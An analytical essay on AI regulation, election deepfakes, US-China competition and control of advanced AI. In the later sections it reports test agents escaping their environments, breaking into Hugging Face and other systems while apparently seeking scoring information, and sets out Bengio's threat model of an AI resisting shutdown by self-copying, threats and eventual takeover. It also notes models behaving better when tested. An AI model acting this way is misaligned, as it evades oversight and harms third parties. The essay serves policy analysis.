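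Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine the comparison more closely in *An FDA for AI*. In their account, drug regulation combines compulsory testing with a veto. Companies must run trials, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether they may sell the drug. Each part strengthens the other. Companies test more than they otherwise would because the regulator is harder to satisfy than they are, and they behave well because they will need its approval for future drugs.

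Drug approval relies on conditions that AI doesn't yet meet. A drug is a particular molecule and stays the same after approval, but a customer can retrain an AI model on new data or connect it to other software, which may make it more dangerous than the version the regulator tested. Doctors also know what drugs tend to damage, such as the liver, and can estimate how often. There are no such estimates, and no agreed warning signs, for catastrophic harm from AI. Testers can look only for dangers they have thought of, and Carpenter and Ezell recall that the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis didn't include a large enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during testing than in use. And unlike a failed drug left on a shelf, a model that its developer never released could still be dangerous, because thieves could steal and run it.

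Manuel's limits address some of these problems. If the tests cover a few named dangers, the government doesn't have to measure everything that might go wrong, and very large training runs are hard to hide because they need so much computing power. The limits don't help if someone alters a model after approval. Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude that approval is impossible. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 gave the federal government no veto over new drugs, and review before sale came only in the 1930s, as pharmacology and testing methods improved. Carpenter and Ezell worry about learning that gradually with AI, because the worst accidents might leave no chance to apply the lesson.

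A different complaint is that the FDA is too cautious to be a good model for regulating AI. The newsletter post *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, from Out of Control, points out that the agency approved the beta blocker propranolol three years after it was available in Europe, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. Experts have estimated that such delays cause thousands of deaths a year. The same could happen with AI if a regulator demanded proof that every model was useful and safe for every purpose. Testing for a few weapons-related abilities doesn't require a trial on thousands of patients and should take far less time, as long as the list of abilities doesn't keep growing.

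### Testing rules in Washington and Brussels

The Trump administration was at first unenthusiastic about AI regulation, but by 2026 it was reportedly planning to vet frontier models before release. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, discussed on a Lawfare podcast why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to make vetting compulsory. In June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its new model Fable 5 days after launch, citing national security. Anthropic disputed the danger and pointed out that rival models could do the same thing. Gillian Hadfield describes the episode in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) and complains that no neutral body existed to settle the dispute.

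Hadfield supports the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that comes close to what Manuel asked for. It would require verification of the most powerful models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, would set the acceptable level of risk, and private verifiers would test the models and report to it at least twice a year. If a verifier found a model too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block its release. The bill would give NIST a much stronger role than Walker wanted, which was to advise other agencies. Hadfield helped devise the scheme, so she is not a neutral source on it. She says licensed private firms are needed because the tests don't exist yet. Carpenter and Ezell found much the same gap.

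In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

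The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic risks" (ITPro, *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*). Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). Developers do most of the testing, so the system is closer to a tax return that the authorities may audit than to drug approval. In early December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research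 exemption covers such tests.

### O'Connor and the lesson of social media

O'Connor is more concerned with what AI will do to public information than with weapons. She lists four arguments that social media companies used against regulation, which were that it would violate free speech, stifle innovation and help foreign competitors, and that companies and users could manage without it. She thinks the country's acceptance of these arguments led to polarization and disinformation, which Russia then exploited. She doesn't want AI developers to avoid regulation with the same arguments.

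O'Connor's main evidence is a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018), by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral. They followed about 126,000 fact-checked stories on Twitter from 2006 to 2017 and found that false ones spread faster and farther than true ones. O'Connor reports this correctly but misstates the study's best-known figure, writing that users share "novel and emotion evoking information 70% more than true news". The study found that *false* news was 70% more likely to be retweeted than true news. The researchers offered novelty as a possible reason.

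She then blames the platforms' algorithms for burying the truth, but the study didn't show that they did. The researchers didn't measure what Twitter's ranking software did, and Twitter had no ranked feed for most of the period. They found that automated accounts spread true and false stories at the same rate, and concluded that people accounted for the difference in how the stories spread. Algorithms may still have made matters worse, on Twitter later or on other platforms, but showing that would take other evidence. If people like to pass on false stories, changing the companies' incentives will solve only part of the problem.

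O'Connor's point about self-regulation has support beyond the study, because a company that earns money from attention has a reason to leave such habits alone. She is vague about what to do instead. Her closest example is the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill that had passed the Senate when she wrote. It didn't become law, and in June 2026 a new version with 73 co-sponsors was still waiting for a committee to consider it.

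### Coons and the election deepfakes

Coons proposes a specific bill and cites three audio clips to support it. In Nigeria, a recording appeared to show the presidential candidate Peter Obi calling the 2023 election a "religious war". In Chicago, a clip seemed to show the mayoral candidate Paul Vallas excusing the police killing of civilians. In Slovakia, a fake conversation about buying votes between a journalist and Michal Šimečka, the leader of a pro-Western party, appeared in the 48 hours before the 2023 election, when the law limits campaigning and news coverage. Šimečka's party lost by five points after polls had shown a closer race.

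None of these cases shows that a deepfake changed a result, and Coons concedes that it's "not evident" whether one ever has. The article he cites on the Nigerian clip dates from April 2023, after the February vote, and its headline reports only that Obi's party called the audio fake. Vallas finished first in the round of voting that followed his clip and lost the runoff five weeks later. The Slovak case is the most troubling because of its timing. But Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik, in *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024), point to conditions that had already made many Slovak voters receptive to pro-Russian disinformation. Those conditions, or ordinary polling error, could also explain a gap between the polls and the result, so the gap can't be used to isolate the clip's effect.

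The Protect Elections From Deceptive AI Act would ban people from knowingly distributing "materially deceptive" AI-generated audio or video of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money. The candidate could sue for damages and ask a court to stop the distribution. The bill exempts parody, satire, and news outlets that clearly warn their audience. It wouldn't have applied to any of Coons's three examples, since two happened abroad and the other concerned a mayor. A lawsuit would also do little against an anonymous clip that appears two days before a vote. It would work better against a campaign or political committee that openly pays for a deceptive ad.

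The 2023 version expired with the last Congress. On March 31, 2025, Coons, Amy Klobuchar, Josh Hawley, Susan Collins and Michael Bennet introduced a new one, the U.S. Congress' *S. 1213* (2025), which went to the Senate Rules Committee. It was still there in June 2026 with no vote scheduled, according to ModernAction's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act*. In July Adam Schiff and Ro Khanna reintroduced a separate bill, the AI Ads Act, which targets fraudulent misrepresentation of candidates, as IANS reported in *Bill Targets Fraudulent AI Political Ads* (2026).

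Another Coons bill, the NO FAKES Act, has done better, though it isn't an election law. It cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee on June 18, 2026. The bill would give everyone a property right in their own voice and likeness, and platforms that made no good-faith effort to remove unauthorized copies could owe up to $750,000 per work, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*. Its main supporters include actors and musicians, and YouTube, which Google owns, also backs it. Several senators from both parties worry that it would discourage lawful speech.

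In 2024 Coons counted nineteen states with rules on AI in elections, and by July 2026 about thirty had laws against deceptive AI ads. In August 2025 a federal judge in California struck down two state laws on election deepfakes, one on free-speech grounds and the other because federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

Montana's law required a disclosure on deepfake campaign material, according to *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads* (Ambarian, 2026). A political committee had sent out flyers with photographs of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained, and the committee sued. On September 16, 2026, a federal judge agreed that protecting elections is a compelling interest but found that the law restricted speech by its content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored,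 according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. The preliminary order protects only the committee and its treasurer, so Montana can still enforce the law against others. Coons's bill has an exception for satire, but a court would still have to decide before election day whether a flyer like these qualified.

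## The race with China and who should control advanced AI

American testing laws would not bind a laboratory in Beijing, and the contributors disagree most sharply about how the United States should respond to that. Ewbank, the former CIA official, concludes that the United States must reach AGI first. She argues in her last paragraph that China is striving for AGI, that AGI could give the Communist Party even more control over society, and that getting there first would let the United States keep the technology in line with democratic values and human rights. Bengio doesn't mention her paper, but he writes that racing to AGI ahead of adversaries could greatly increase its other dangers, including dangers to democracy.

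There is good evidence for the Chinese ambition. In a memo, SCSP (2025), a Washington think tank founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, counts at least two Chinese national programs that openly aim at AGI, while the United States has no program of that name. Both Chinese programs are research institutes in Beijing, and the memo describes one as dedicated to "safe and controllable" AGI. But Ewbank doesn't discuss how long an American lead would last or what the United States would do with it. A lead would protect democratic values only if Americans could control the system they built, and Bengio doubts that they could.

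### Bengio's case against racing

Bengio sorts the dangers of AGI and ASI into four kinds, because a measure against one can make another worse. Adversaries could use AI to make weapons of mass destruction or attack computer networks. AI could weaken democracy through persuasion campaigns tailored to each voter. Whoever controls the first ASI might become powerful enough to stop anyone else from building one. Humans could also lose control of the system. A race mainly addresses the danger from adversaries and leaves less time to deal with the others.

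The concentration of power is an especially serious problem for Ewbank, who assumes that a democracy that wins the race will remain a democracy. Bengio expects some people to be strongly tempted to use an ASI against their opponents, and to excuse it by saying that their opponents would otherwise have done it first. He wants safeguards even against a "self-coup", in which a leader who took office lawfully seizes unlawful powers.

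He argues that humans could lose control of an AI even if nobody programmed it to want to survive, because a system with a long-term goal usually has to keep running to achieve it. People would rightly want to turn off a machine that threatened to do harm, but a sufficiently capable one could foresee this and make itself hard to turn off by copying itself across the internet. It could then influence people through persuasion, threats or cyberattacks. Once robots could do the work that it needed people for, it would have a reason to eliminate humanity, perhaps with a new virus.

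The early steps of the argument are better supported than the later ones. A program that spends ten minutes on a task has little to gain from surviving, and engineers might build systems that accept being turned off. Bengio answers that no highly reliable method exists for building AI that is guaranteed to be safe, and that commercial and military customers will pay for systems that plan and act alone. Someone could also deliberately give a machine the goal of self-preservation, since some groups want ASI to replace humanity. The final step, elimination, requires abilities far beyond what any AI system had in 2024.

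Some of Bengio's evidence is now dated. He pointed to OpenAI's o1, which solved 97.8% of simple block-stacking problems, up from 35.5%, and warned that better planning would soon make AI more capable of acting on its own. AI agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. He also cited a survey of nearly 3,000 published machine-learning researchers, in which between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The survey shows that the worry is common in the field, but it can't show that the estimates are accurate.

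In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that hundreds of agents took part and seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic later reported that its models had also reached the open internet and attacked the security systems of three organizations. According to Just Security, neither company noticed until days or weeks later.

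The Hugging Face break-in fits part of Bengio's argument, since the agents took a harmful step that nobody had asked for, because it seemed useful for their assigned task. It also resembles his warning that a system trained to maximize rewards may try to take control of whatever gives out the rewards. The break-in is weaker evidence about self-preservation, because the agents seem to have been looking for information about scoring.

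Bengio's first remedy is to invest heavily in developing AI whose safety guarantees would still hold at the level of AGI and ASI, and to get results before any company reaches that level. He would share some of this research worldwide, such as ways to evaluate risks, but withhold the parts that would also make AI more capable. He also wants governments to know much more about frontier AI development and have much more control over it.

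The other two remedies are international. Bengio suggests a network of nonprofit laboratories in different countries under multilateral control, citing the physics laboratory CERN and the International Atomic Energy Agency as examples. He calls both "non-governmental", but member states govern them, so rivals would have to agree on a great deal before such a laboratory could open. He also wants technology to check that countries obey a treaty. Software is easy to hide, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, which few companies can make. Mechanisms built into the chips could help inspectors check how a country uses them.

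As Bengio acknowledges, no reliable method of this kind existed in 2024. He also doesn't explain what the United States should do if China refuses to cooperate. Ewbank could fairly reply that slowing down because of a treaty nobody can verify is also risky.

### Allison and the nuclear precedent

Allison supports both American leadership and talks with China. His first takeaway is that nobody knows the risks, and he then advises readers to consult history. In 1945 Henry Stimson, the hard-headed secretary of war, wanted to share control of the atomic bomb with Britain and Stalin's Soviet Union. Ten years later Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on governments to abolish war. Allison concludes that people confused about AI today are no more confused than the best minds of that time.

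His third takeaway is that the American national security community is "virtually unanimous" about staying ahead in AI, though he adds "whatever that means" when he mentions supremacy. The fourth is that Washington should explore arms control with Beijing. The fifth is that AI differs from nuclear weapons more than it resembles them.

The sixth is good news. The world had gone 78 years without a war between great powers or the use of a nuclear weapon in war, and only nine states had nuclear weapons, where President Kennedy had expected 25 to 30 by the 1970s. (The claim about great-power war leaves out Korea, where American and Chinese troops fought each other.) Allison credits statecraft as well as luck, but he thinks the first two achievements are unlikely to last another generation.

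The fifth takeaway seriously weakens the fourth. Governments invented nuclear weapons and kept a monopoly on them, whereas private companies own the leading AI models and decide which risks to accept. Allison expects Washington to be no more successful at limiting AI than it was at limiting social media, unless there is a catastrophe. If Allison is right, an American president would have little to offer China in a treaty, because he couldn't promise that American companies would obey it.

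Some of Allison's examples apply to AI better than others. The superpowers could limit the warheads they deployed because satellites could count missile silos and submarines, but satellites can't count AI models, which are files that anyone with access can copy. Nonproliferation worked partly because bomb fuel is hard to make, and advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. The best example is the permissive action link, an electronic lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without the president's authorization. The United States was safer if Soviet weapons had such locks too, whether or not the two sides trusted each other or limited their arsenals. Likewise, the United States and China each benefit if the other's developers can keep control of their AI systems.

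So the nuclear record supports exchanging safety methods and warnings much more than it supports limiting what each side may build. The timing is also discouraging, since the first treaties limiting the superpowers' arsenals came in 1972, 27 years after Hiroshima, and Allison says AI is moving far faster than nuclear weapons did. However, the order against Anthropic's Fable 5 suggests that he may have underestimated Washington's power over companies.

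### What the government should run

Allison calls proposals to nationalize the leading AI companies "sheer fantasy". He writes that Americans trusted their government after it won the Second World War but do not trust it now, and that politicians depend on wealthy donors and companies for money. Bengio also thinks outright nationalization is unlikely. He prefers partnerships in which most frontier work happens under "a secured governmental umbrella", with safe commercial products as spin-offs. These partnerships would still take the most important decisions away from the companies, so Allison's point about donors counts against them too.

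David Ignatius, the *Washington Post* columnist, gives his answer in his title, *No Manhattan Project for AI, but Maybe a Los Alamos*. The Manhattan Project was the entire wartime effort to build the bomb, including the factories, and Los Alamos was the laboratory where scientists designed it. Bengio cites the column in support of public-private partnerships. Walker wants the urgency of the 1960s space race without government subsidies, although the government paid for the space race.

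Poneman has the most detailed plan. He rejects a Manhattan Project for AI because private companies already have the talent and the money. Some estimate that the prize these companies are competing for is worth $14 quadrillion in present value. That is more than a century of the world's economic output at its 2024 level, and Poneman admits it may be wildly overstated. But the Manhattan Project's institutions survive in the Department of Energy. The department has 17 national laboratories, which companies and universities help run, and three of the world's fastest supercomputers.

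Poneman thinks the Department of Energy's experience would suit AI. It has guarded nuclear secrets for almost eighty years. Its Idaho laboratory helps competing reactor companies while keeping each one's designs secret from the others, and could serve as a model for work with rival AI developers. The department also knows about electricity, which may be the worst bottleneck. He cites projections that data centers' share of American electricity use will rise from 4% to 9% by 2030.

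Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, so the record on secrecy is less reassuring than Poneman implies. Poneman also wants the department to help develop AI and govern its safety. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double role in nuclear power, and Congress broke it up in 1974, partly because promoting the industry conflicted with regulating it.

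Poneman would add a comprehensive law on the deployment, use and export of AI, modeled on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. He argues that the internet shows the harm in waiting, because it was open from the start and engineers have had to add security later. The 1954 law let private companies enter, under federal license, a field that the government had controlled. An AI law would have to control companies that already own the technology, so they would have more reason to fight it.

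When Poneman wrote, the Energy Department had just launched an initiative called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology, or FASST. It is unclear what became of it under that name. Its nearest successor is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025. According to an article from the Alexander Hamilton Society, the department leads the mission and uses its 17 laboratories, federal supercomputers and scientific data to build a shared AI platform for research. The mission is close to Poneman's plan for the laboratories, but its purpose is scientific discovery, and it doesn't put frontier companies under government control.

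The order describes the mission as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but an opinion piece in the South China Morning Post called the comparison misleading. In November 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, The Washington Times (2024) reported. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) agreed that the United States should lead but thought the Apollo program was a better model because it drew on the whole of society.

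In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Schmidt and his co-authors warned against treating AI as an all-or-nothing battle for dominance, according to Fortune (2025). They expect rivals to sabotage any country that seems about to win, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If they are right, Ewbank's race could provoke an attack before it gave any advantage. According to Semafor, experts at RAND objected that cloud computing leaves no single site to disable and that a rival's AI progress is harder to detect than nuclear work.

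### Chips and the size of the gap

The collection contains little on export controls, though they are the main American tool for slowing China's AI. Poneman remarks in passing that the controls struggle to keep up with new chips, and his proposed AI law would cover exports. Bengio considers chip scarcity as a means of verification. Nye goes a little further in the op-ed that Arab News ran, with remarks on chips and the nuclear suppliers' agreement. None of the three says whether the controls should be tighter.

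Washington has since tightened its export controls on chips. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Chinese developers had been using such centers abroad to reach chips they couldn't import. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

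The United States has a very large lead in AI hardware. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites estimates that Huawei will produce 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States, and that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Yet China's best openly released models are only some months behind the leading public American ones, whereas the experts Nye cited in 2024 put the gap at a year or two. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the real gap may be larger.

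Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI. It describes the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would require companies to check where their chips are. These checks would help against smuggling, but a treaty inspector would also need to know what the chips were doing.

Denial and verification may also conflict. Bengio's plan depends on a supply chain with few makers, but export controls give China a strong reason to build its own. If China succeeds, inspectors could no longer rely on safeguards that American suppliers had built in.

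### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The pessimists in Aspen were too gloomy about talks, but so far not about arms control. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue whose next round would begin in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. That usage covers ordinary AI as well as ASI, which will make it harder to define what a treaty forbids.

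Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Allison's example of the electronic locks supports this sort of cooperation. But in September Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. It is unclear what the Shenzhen meeting achieved.

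Chinese officials now speak about the danger in terms that Bengio might use. According to China's account of the September talks, Xi wants AI "always under human control" (Stan, 2026, *'Always under human control'*). In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned in *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Such statements are easy to make, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in getting the leader to slow down, but they make it harder to argue that Beijing doesn't understand the risk.

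Public statements about the incident channel still don't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel also depends on each country's monitoring at home, which diplomats can't improve by themselves. A government can't warn a rival about an escape that its own companies haven't noticed, and OpenAI and Anthropic both took days or weeks to notice theirs.

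### What would settle the race question

Much of the disagreement between Ewbank and Bengio depends on whether developers can control systems more capable than themselves. If researchers found a control method that withstood tests designed to break it and kept working as models grew stronger, there would be much less reason to share Bengio's fear of rogue AI, and the case for building advanced AI first would be stronger. His worry about concentrated power would remain. More break-ins by unmonitored AI agents would support his fear of rogue AI and weaken the case for racing, because the winner might not be able to control the AI it had built.

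The best argument for staying ahead is that a country with a lead of a year, rather than a month, can delay a dangerous model without falling behind. But the lead provides no such safety margin if companies use all of it to go faster. The argument would be stronger if American companies had agreed in advance which test results would make them stop, and for how long.

The two governments could test fairly cheaply whether verification works. Each could hide a large training run in one of several data centers and let the other's inspectors look for it. A treaty would become a real alternative to racing if the inspectors kept finding the runs. If they kept missing them, Ewbank's distrust of China would be easier to defend, though Americans would be no better able to control the AI they built.
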